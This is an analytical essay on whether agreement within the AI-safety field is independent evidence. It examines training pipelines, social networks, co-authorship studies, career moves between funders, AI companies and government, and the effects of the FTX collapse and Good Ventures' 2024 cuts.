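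The infant treatment is only one precedent. It can't show how often disputed claims survive this kind of scrutiny, and so it is no reason to expect claims in AI strategy to hold up.

The call for eradication is a closer parallel to the field's claims about strategy, because it concerned what people should aim for, which no trial could settle. An outsider who arrived in malaria research a few years later would have found wide support for eradication and could easily have assumed that the experts had concluded it was feasible. To find out what the experts thought, she would have had to look for opinions from around the time of the foundation's announcement, before its partners reorganised their work around the new goal. Newspapers reported the experts' doubts within five months of the announcement.

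## Shared forums, training and social circles

People can come to agree without the influence of money or deference. Those who heard the same arguments in the same order, from friends who already accepted them, tend to find the same conclusions obvious and overlook the same things. In a survey like Clarke's, many of them could honestly say they relied on their own judgement.

### How newcomers learn the field

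Newcomers to AI safety soon encounter a short list of organisations. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide that invites mathematicians into the field, recommends two programmes, MATS and SPAR, which pair beginners with a mentor for a first research project. It also lists four funders and seven institutes, many of which offer fellowships or long visits. One of the funders, Coefficient Giving, has funded MATS and at least four of the seven institutes, so training and funding are not wholly separate.

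Many people start earlier, in a student reading group. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post by someone sympathetic to the cause, warns that members may skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments, and that others may notice they are confused and believe them anyway. The post also discusses the reply that people can do useful work without understanding why it matters. That may well be true of an engineer, but an outsider can then infer very little from her agreement.

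Field builders often reason that recruiting two people like themselves multiplies their impact, according to *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*. A group that recruits this way grows without becoming more varied.

The research fellowships are hard to get into. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports. Mentors with so many applicants can easily favour those who already think as they do, perhaps without noticing. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of this circle more credible.)

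Members then publish and argue in the same places. Many alignment researchers gather on LessWrong, and some post their findings there before anywhere else. Even professional alignment researchers must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the site's more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

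Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same handful of buildings in a few cities. It says it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. Researchers who object to a popular research plan may therefore be criticizing the work a housemate is employed to do.

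Members of such a circle can repeat work that outsiders have already done. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, became very popular with trainees. Researchers in natural language processing complained that the trainees ignored mainstream venues and so reinvented existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

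Dissent can shrink even if nobody changes their mind or feels pressure to. Suppose half the students starting a course are worried about AI catastrophe and half are sceptical. Four steps follow: finishing the course, attending a conference, winning a fellowship and taking a job. If sceptics are 70% as likely as worried students to take each step, only about 24% as many sceptics as worried students will reach the job (0.7<sup>4</sup>), and worried people will make up 81% of those who do. A sceptic may leave simply because the work seems less important to her than to her friends.

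### When sharing results makes a group less reliable

A group can also lose dissent because its members learn from each other too quickly. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses a model proposed by two economists to simulate scientists choosing between two methods.

1. Everyone knows how often the old method works. Nobody knows whether the new one is better or worse, though it is in fact slightly better.
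2. In each round, each scientist uses whichever method she currently thinks is better.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and revises her opinion of the new method by Bayes' theorem.
4. Using the old method yields no information about the new one. If everyone gives up on the new method, no further evidence arrives and the group never returns to it.

Zollman compared groups in which all scientists see each other's results with sparser groups, such as a ring in which each scientist sees only her two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups settled on a method sooner, but more often chose the worse one.

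A simplified version of one round shows why. Six scientists each try the new method 1,000 times. It works 50.1% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one, and each scientist drops it if fewer than half of the trials she has seen succeeded. In the fully connected group, all six see the same 6,000 trials. There is a 43% chance that fewer than half of those trials succeed, in which case all six scientists drop the better method at once.

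On the ring, each scientist sees only 3,000 trials and is misled slightly more often, 45% of the time. But two scientists on opposite sides of the ring have no data in common. Everyone drops the method only if both are misled, which happens at most 20% of the time. Otherwise, somebody keeps testing the method, and her results may persuade the others to return to it. The ring is also slower, because good results don't reach everyone either.

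*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) found that this effect holds only for some settings of the model. It fades when the new method is clearly better or when scientists collect more data. The simplified version behaves in the same way:

| Success rate of the new method | Trials per scientist | Fully connected group drops it | Ring drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
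| 50.1% | 1,000 | 43% | at most 20% |
| 51% | 1,000 | 6% | at most 2% |
| 51% | 10,000 | less than one in a million | less than one in a million |

In the last row, scientists in a ring gain nothing and learn more slowly. Rosenstock and her colleagues therefore thought that reducing contact between scientists was poor general advice. Zollman had already found mixed results with two other models. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), more contact sometimes helped a group reach both agreement and the truth.

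AI strategists face both kinds of question. Evidence about how long a task current models can complete arrives every few months, and sharing it quickly can only help. Evidence about whether a research plan would make far more capable systems safe is scarce and ambiguous, as in the first row. If everyone in a close group drops such a plan after the same discouraging result, nobody will produce the result that might have revived it. The comparison is loose because AI strategists exchange arguments more often than trial results, and a persuasive argument can mislead people even without an unlucky result.

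### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's culture

The best-known study of these channels is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. It is qualitative and aims to describe in detail the field's *epistemic culture*, the habits by which its members decide what counts as knowledge.

Ahmed and colleagues examined four sites:

- *Online community-building*, meaning web forums and career advice.
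- *AI forecasting*.
- *AI safety research*, including how papers circulate.
- *Prize competitions*.

The study concludes that communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research sustain each other. The funders' essay contests of 2022 and 2023 fit this description, since the funders set both the questions and the prizes. The study also argues that members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives their ideas a lasting place in public debate.

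The study shows how the channels connect, but not whether they produce more agreement than those of other fields. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth. Most academic specialities have their own meetings, prizes and career paths, so a reader would need a comparison to know whether this one is unusually closed. The paper also appeared in a special issue with a critical purpose. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors thought that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what computer scientists could publish.

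The people the paper describes said little of substance about it at first. When somebody posted the abstract on one of the field's forums, a reader said he couldn't find the main point, and the short discussion that followed was about formatting. Elsewhere, members of the field have raised a more substantial objection, that "the AI safety community" lumps together people who have little in common. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is a professor who came to the subject after a long career in machine learning, not through a student group and a Berkeley fellowship.

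Later researchers have partly accepted the criticism. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) say in *Studying People to Study AI* that AI safety has responded to charges of ideological homogeneity by taking in broader perspectives, including work on governance and the safety of whole systems. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. This was a small pilot with one coder, and few papers in any field can cite a replication of a result they are announcing. Still, outsiders will find it hard to rely on results that only the group itself has checked.

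### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one boundary of the community, between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set, which left 4,564 people.

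Their main measure is *homophily*, the share of these links that join two people on the same side. It was 83.1% overall. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher because it counts each link between the two sides once, while the separate figures each count it, which lowers both.

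Some of this separation comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to a side by the keywords in their papers, so a paper written by two people counts toward both of their labels. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had keywords from both sides. The division is probably real, but the 83% figure overstates how cleanly it splits the researchers.

Most of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers run through a few people, mainly because any research network has a few people with very many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58% of these chains and the best-connected 5% lay on 88%. When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 53%. There is better evidence that fewer people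 can reach each other across the two groups, since chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Co-authorship is a poor guide to what people believe, because co-authors may disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe and strangers may have learned the same answer from the same blog. The study leaves out forum posts and preprints, where much of the discussion takes place. It also measures the distance between safety and ethics, so it cannot show how alike safety researchers are. To find that out, someone would have to ask the people in the network for their forecasts and test whether close collaborators give more similar answers than distant ones. Even if they did, they might have become collaborators because they already agreed.

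### What happened when eminent scientists died

It is hard to tell whether a close circle keeps other ideas out or those ideas are just worse. Economists tested this in the life sciences by studying what happened after leading scientists died early. An early death removes the person at the centre of a circle for reasons unrelated to the merit of their ideas.

The first study, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang in 2010, covered 112 eminent scientists. After one of them died, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen, compared the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who had died prematurely with those of similar scientists who were still alive. After a death, collaborators published much less in the dead scientist's subfield,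 while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

The last result matters most here because it suggests that outsiders had something to contribute even while they stayed away. Otherwise, their papers should have been mediocre. Few of the dead scientists had been editing journals or awarding grants at the time, so direct obstruction explains little of the pattern. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own area. They also entered less readily where the surviving collaborators were close-knit or controlled journals and funding, which suggests that a leader's collaborators can deter outsiders even after the leader dies.

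This is stronger evidence about cause than any available for AI strategy, but it comes from biology, where researchers can test a newcomer's claim in a laboratory. The studies also counted papers and citations, not beliefs, and an increase of 8% is modest. The evidence gives reason to expect that a field with dominant figures is missing some good work, but it doesn't show that those figures are wrong.

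### What close contact is good for

Members of the field defend its closeness mainly by saying that it speeds up their work. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a new research team, said that applicants he already knew were much easier to assess than strangers. People who share a vocabulary can also debate a question without first defining their terms.

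Some theory supports insular communities, whose scientists talk mostly to experts in their own field. In the model in *Testimonial Norms*, these communities make discoveries faster. But when people sometimes misunderstand each other, the communities' results also reach everyone else less accurately. An outsider such as a civil servant therefore receives less accurate results and benefits little from the faster discoveries.

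The argument from speed also relies on a disputed claim. Someone who expects superintelligent AI within a few years has good reason to skip slow review, but that forecast is one of the claims outsiders most want reviewed. If a funder paid them, reviewers from other fields could finish in weeks, which is faster than publishing in a journal.

A better defence is that the circle contains rivals. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 interviews with experts, who were asked to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. They were more divided than an outsider might expect. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas likewise argue that the usual picture of two camps, safety and ethics, hides disagreements within each. In one forum debate, the head of a Berkeley organisation said that most of what the effective altruist part of the field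 does is harmful, and that he would give up much of his resources to reduce its influence.

Another participant in that debate compared the factions to Protestant denominations, whose differences look much larger from inside than from outside. He pointed out that most of the factions unite to support AI legislation, interpretability research and warnings to policymakers. Both descriptions can be accurate. Agreement between the factions is the strongest evidence on points they usually dispute, such as how hard alignment is or whether to cooperate with AI companies. They have much less reason to question the belief that AI could cause an extreme catastrophe, because that belief brought most of them into the field.

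Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers generally consider AI beyond human control a negligible risk for the foreseeable future. Their shared scepticism should also count for less, because they too work mostly with one another. Agreement between ethics and safety researchers is harder to attribute to a shared social circle. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque AI systems, results that others cannot reproduce and inadequate governance. Both groups may be inclined to favour more oversight of AI companies, but they reached these concerns through different training and with few co-authors in common.

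## Staff moving between funders, laboratories, think tanks and governments

Suppose a think tank, an AI company and a government agency all tell the civil servant that powerful models should be tested for dangerous abilities before release. The three have different purposes and sources of money, so she counts three opinions. Then she learns that a researcher, Ines, drafted the proposal at the think tank, joined the company to put it into practice, and now advises the agency.

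The company's and the agency's agreement is still good evidence for the proposal if Ines only brought it to their attention and they examined it themselves, but it adds little evidence if they hired her as their testing expert and took her word for it. Ines may also now have a stake in the answer, since someone who runs a testing programme has a lot to lose by deciding that the tests don't work.

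Specialists change jobs in every small field, and most moves do not weaken the evidence. A move matters when outsiders rely on the two institutions to check each other. Sue Desmond-Hellmann ran the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020 and now sits on OpenAI's board, but nobody was relying on the foundation to check OpenAI's claims about its models.

### Moves on the public record

| Person | Earlier posts | Later post | Date |
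|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director of CSET, then the White House | President of RAND | July 2022 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then founder of the Alignment Research Center | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute | April 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Chief executive of Open Philanthropy, then the Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic | January 2025 |
| Jacob Trefethen | Coefficient Giving | OpenAI Foundation | Announced March 2026 |
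| Michael Belinsky | Schmidt Sciences | OpenAI Foundation | July 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | The US institute, where he remains an adviser | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | September 2026 |

Matheny had directed the US intelligence agencies' research arm before he founded CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid to set up. When RAND (2022) appointed him, it said its search committee had reviewed nearly 200 potential leaders. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), preventing technological disaster was one of his few priorities when he arrived. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now funds RAND too, so CSET and RAND have shared both a leader and a funder.

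RAND is too large for one donor to control. RAND's *How We Are Funded* reports more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, and lists US federal agencies among the main sponsors of its research. Its AI centre depends more on philanthropy. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* says that donors support much of the centre's research, and that the centre and METR run a project called Canary to evaluate the risks of advanced models. If RAND and METR both warn about a model, a civil servant should ask whether both warnings came from Canary.

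RAND has also brought outsiders into its AI work. In RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era* (2026), Michael Mazarr recalls that he and several colleagues joined that work about two and a half years earlier to add a background in national security and international relations. RAND published its reassuring study of AI and biological attacks under Matheny, so it was not simply repeating its funder's fears.

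Of the two recruits to the OpenAI Foundation, Belinsky is more relevant to agreement on AI. He had led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, as Manifund reports. If he chooses AI safety grants in his new job, Schmidt Sciences and the foundation will both have relied partly on his judgement. Trefethen's move provides almost no evidence about agreement on AI, because he had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient and, according to Bret Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, is in charge of life sciences.

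The OpenAI Foundation has much closer ties to OpenAI itself than to other funders. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. In June 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also had a vote on the company's board, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). This overlap is a stronger reason to doubt that the foundation can judge OpenAI independently than any of its hires from Coefficient.

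Cotra and Carlsmith, who wrote some of Open Philanthropy's best-known reports, have also left. Cotra went to METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, and she sits on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety work. Carlsmith announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Agreement among Coefficient, Anthropic and METR about how AI might go wrong now partly reflects thinking that Cotra, Carlsmith and Karnofsky developed as colleagues at one funder. Their reports remain public, so readers can still check the arguments for themselves. Carlsmith recalls an early meeting at which his team discussed how its work should serve a thoughtful reader who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff.

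### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

These ties go back at least to March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid over three years. As part of an accompanying partnership, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from his role rather than from OpenAI's use of the money.

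OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy answered with this larger proposal. It gave several reasons:

- Companies at the forefront of AI would probably be essential to making safety research respectable and possible, and OpenAI and DeepMind were the two that best fitted the description.
- If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk.
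- Plans for ten or more years ahead were unreliable, so a close relationship would be more useful than a bet on one line of research.
- OpenAI had other large sources of income, so it would not depend too heavily on one funder.

Open Philanthropy disclosed in its explanation that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the explanation before publication.

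The advisers' role matters more to the evidence than the engagement does. Open Philanthropy said it had identified the two leading companies "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and at least two of those advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at one of the companies, OpenAI. They may not have supplied that judgement, and Open Philanthropy had also talked to safety organisations and other AI laboratories. But an outsider could not treat Open Philanthropy's high opinion of OpenAI as independent of OpenAI's opinion of itself. Open Philanthropy also counted the "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier. It is sensible to want such relationships with a partner, but they make it harder to assess the partner independently.

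The judgement about OpenAI's importance turned out to be right. Whether the partnership changed OpenAI is a separate question, which Open Philanthropy put first on its list for follow-up. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. Later events suggest that a board seat gives less control over the company than it appears to. The board removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but soon brought him back, and only one of the directors from that time still has a seat.

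By September 2026, three of the four people named in the disclosure worked at Anthropic: Dario Amodei as chief executive, Daniela Amodei as president, and Karnofsky, now her husband, on safety policy. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had not announced Karnofsky's hiring. The fourth, Christiano, was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Outsiders know about the old household because Open Philanthropy disclosed it. Without that disclosure, they would find it much harder to see how closely the leading figures at these organisations are connected.

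### Fellowships that place people in government

Funders can also pay for people to start their careers in government. According to Berger and Oehlsen, fellowships that help people into government offices, nonprofits and AI companies are a key part of Open Philanthropy's work. Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute's fellows, who critics feared would turn officials' attention to speculative catastrophes.

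Berger and Oehlsen argue for such programmes because governments need more expertise to respond to AI and the field has far too few trained people. This is a good reason to have the fellowships, but it doesn't answer the worry about a single funder, because an office that badly needs technical help can still get all of it from people selected by one funder's grantee.

Outsiders can also infer less from a fellow's appointment than from an ordinary hire. An office that spends its own budget on an AI specialist gives up some other employee, so it must have wanted her expertise. If a foundation pays, the office gives up very little. Researchers could measure the fellows' effect by comparing the later positions on AI bills of offices that received a fellow and offices that asked for one but didn't get one. Any difference would probably be due to the fellows, though they might have caused it by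 explaining the evidence well.

### How testing for dangerous abilities reached government

The idea that outsiders should test models for dangerous abilities, and that developers should tie their safeguards to the results, is unusually easy to trace through the people who took it from job to job.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where he launched the testing programme that later became part of METR. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the centre test it, so the model was examined by an organisation that the company's own former head of alignment research had founded. The tests were a real check on the model because they could have found something alarming, but they did not validate the testing method, since nobody knew how well such tests would predict what a model might do in the world.

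AI companies then turned the second part of the idea into if-then policies. Berger and Oehlsen name six institutions that helped develop them: Anthropic, METR, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Carnegie Endowment and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Five of the six have a connection to Christiano or Karnofsky. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and started the programme now at METR, and in September 2023 he joined the advisory board of the British department's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the UK's AI Security Institute. Karnofsky moved from Open Philanthropy to Carnegie, where he wrote about the principles behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic then hired him to work on the policy's design, as his Harvard profile, *Holden Karnofsky*, recounts. While at Carnegie, he belonged to an OECD expert group on the future of AI.

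Anthropic already had its policy when Karnofsky was writing about it at Carnegie, so his later move to the company can't be why it adopted the policy. Neither man had worked for Google DeepMind, so that company may have examined the idea afresh, although it was also helping to develop the idea alongside the others. The companies may also have favoured voluntary policies partly because the alternative was stricter law.

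In April 2024 the idea reached the US government through an appointment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Christiano, who had started the best-known outside testing programme, as the institute's head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security.

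The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose scientists specialise in measurement and were as well placed as anyone to examine the tests. Before Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over it because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources and didn't say whether they worked at NIST. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work that President Biden's executive order required on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

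Kaushik also understood the scientists' unease. He said NIST was used to methodical, well-grounded measurement and was now trying to build a programme for testing "hypothetical risks". This objection is better than the one about effective altruism because it would apply to anyone who got the job. In VentureBeat's report of the dispute, though, neither side offered evidence on whether the tests predicted harm. The department appointed Christiano despite the objections.

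After a change of government, staff cuts in February 2025 threatened the young institute's survival, according to Fortune (2025). Four months later the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. Christiano stayed on as an adviser. Officials with no attachment to their predecessors' safety programme had decided that the government still needed such a body. Their decision is the best evidence in this history that the idea appeals to people outside the circle that produced it. It suggests that officials found testing useful, but has little bearing on whether the companies set their thresholds in the right place.

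An outsider who can't tell which of these institutions checked the idea can still estimate how strongly their adoption supports it. Suppose a careful review approves a sound idea 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time, so an approval doubles the odds that the idea is sound. An institution that skips the review adopts whatever its new recruit brings. If the outsider thinks each institution was as likely to skip the review as to carry it out, each would adopt a sound idea 90% of the time and an unsound one 70% of the time, so each adoption multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Three adoptions multiply them by about 2.1, only slightly more than one adoption known to follow a careful review. If all three institutions were known to have reviewed the idea independently, their adoptions would multiply the odds by eight.

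### People and institutions that resisted

Moving staff between institutions does not always spread agreement, because the institutions that receive them do not always keep the ideas they bring. Anthropic has loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, even though Karnofsky had come to work on it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the policy's core as a pledge to stop building models that the company could not control. Competition with other companies evidently mattered more than the pledge's standing in the field. Two of Elon Musk's companies, xAI and Tesla, stayed out of the US institute's work from the start, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta agreed to help it.

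People who share an employer or a house can also end up opposed. Dario Amodei was an OpenAI researcher in 2017 and now runs one of its main competitors. On 8 September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

Christiano was appointed to the OpenAI Foundation's board the next day. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He thought the whole industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Joining the board did not stop him from saying this, but Coxon's protest is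 stronger evidence of independence because Coxon lost his job over it, whereas OpenAI presented Christiano's willingness to challenge the company as a reason for choosing him.

He will sit on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI while remaining a senior adviser to the government body that tests the company's models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This keeps his conflict of interest from affecting the government's tests, but it also prevents him from doing the work the government hired him to do.

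## What happened when money was withdrawn: FTX in 2022 and Good Ventures in 2024

Following people from job to job can show how an idea spread, but not whether they would still believe it if their funding stopped. Large amounts of funding did stop twice in recent years, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 and when Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it would no longer fund several kinds of work.

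If people hold their views because of their funding, their research and opinions should shift when the money is withdrawn, whereas people persuaded by argument should keep their views and look for money elsewhere. FTX is the cleaner *natural experiment*, an event that changes one thing for reasons unrelated to what researchers want to study. Like the early deaths of eminent scientists, the cryptocurrency exchange's failure had nothing to do with whether its grantees were right. Good Ventures chose which work to stop funding, so that work already differed from the work it kept funding.

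### The Future Fund's eight months

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Even the lower figure would have put it on a similar level to Open Philanthropy, as *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) pointed out. By its own count, it had made 262 grants and investments by mid-June:

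| Who chose the grants | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | $27m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff, from their own search | 25 | $73m | 1 | $5m |
| Total (rounded separately) | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

The fund had given more than a hundred regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. They chose about four in five of the AI grants, so the decisions were unusually dispersed. But all the money came from one business, and every regrantor's budget disappeared when that business failed.

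The Future Fund committed about $20 million to AI alone in under four months. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $46 million in all of 2023, so the two may briefly have been funding the field at similar rates. It is less clear how much the Future Fund had paid out by November. According to the EA Forum, the fund's grants totalled around $100 million over its lifetime, which is less than the fund had counted by June, so some of the June total may have been promised rather than paid.

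The five people who ran the fund, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November. They wrote in their letter that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They expected many committed grants to go unpaid. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their apology.

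### Unpaid grants and repayments

Some grantees lost money they were counting on. According to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*, the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, an Indian charity that supports gifted children, had expected several years of funding and learned of the collapse from the Effective Altruism Forum. It began looking for other donors, as one would expect of people who already believed in the work.

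FTX's bankruptcy estate could ask grantees who had already been paid to return the money. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. Without suing anyone, they recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post that quotes the findings of a court-appointed examiner. The lawyers decided that the smallest donations weren't worth pursuing, but by then many people who had been given less than $50,000 had received letters demanding repayment.

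*EV updates* reports that Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed several effective altruist projects, paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The American deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, though a grantee in New Zealand thought he might have to wait six years to be certain that none would come.

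The estate also went to court for information about $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Losing FTX as a donor plainly didn't make the center less worried about AI, since it published its statement on the risk of extinction in 2023, after FTX collapsed. But Open Philanthropy, which shared the worry, also funded the center, so the center's leaders did not have to choose between their opinion and their income.

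Most AI grantees were in a similar position. The obvious place for them to look for new money was a funder that saw the danger much as the Future Fund had. People who had adopted that view to please the Future Fund would therefore have had good reason to keep it.

### How Open Philanthropy responded

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to work on the long-term future, including AI safety, while it reconsidered its standards. It kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, it invited people who had lost FTX funding to apply if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruist community, but it did not guarantee that they would be funded.

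Projects that a hundred regrantors had chosen using their own judgment now had to satisfy a single organisation, Open Philanthropy. It expected to become more selective, partly because more projects now needed its money and partly because it had less to give. Its available assets fell by half over this period, largely because Meta's share price fell, and then recovered half of the loss. To set the new standard, staff ranked past grants by both Open Philanthropy and the FTX funders, and estimated which of them Open Philanthropy could afford if it spent its money over 20 to 50 years.

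Some grantees who lost FTX money found other funding. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda had been promised an FTX grant to cover his salary for a period of research. When it fell through, another funder offered a smaller sum and Open Philanthropy paid the difference.

But a second funder does not always leave a project better off. One group was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy around the end of 2022 when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then offered the amount in the group's lower budget, minus the $200,000. A member of the group complained that this freed $200,000 for Open Philanthropy's other priorities and nothing for the smaller fund's. The member admitted that the group had never made clear that the smaller fund's money could pay for other work. An Open Philanthropy employee, who could not identify the case, also thought a funder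 shouldn't agree to a grant and then cut it by the full amount of someone else's.

The collapse almost certainly made the field's funding more concentrated. If the two large funders had each supplied 45% of the money in mid-2022 and a third had supplied 10%, the effective number of funders would have been 2.4. Removing the Future Fund would have cut that to 1.4, even if the other two had kept giving the same amounts. Moskovitz later recalled that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the lack of other donors after it was gone.

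### What people said about Bankman-Fried afterwards

After FTX collapsed, its grantees were free to say what they had kept to themselves, and several people wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had distrusted Bankman-Fried for years. Some had worked at his trading firm, Alameda Research, and left in 2018 after a dispute over how he ran it.

Someone at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, gave the most relevant account. He had privately warned many colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, but Lightcone still accepted a Future Fund grant. He said that he was willing to take money from people he thought immoral, that doing so left more of other funders' money for other projects, and that he expected FTX to impose fewer restrictions. The grant evidently hadn't improved his opinion of the donor. But he had said little in public, and an outsider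 who saw Lightcone take the money could easily have read it as an endorsement.

Fear of losing a grant was only one possible reason for the silence. He said that people who shared their doubts with him usually asked for confidentiality and seemed afraid that Bankman-Fried would retaliate. Hindsight may have made some of these doubts sound firmer than they were. They concerned a donor's character, not AI, so they are not evidence that anyone had been hiding an opinion about timelines or risk. MIRI had often publicly criticised Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, and one person there did not think this had reduced its chance of another grant.

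### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It wrote that rapid expansion had stretched it too thin, and that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

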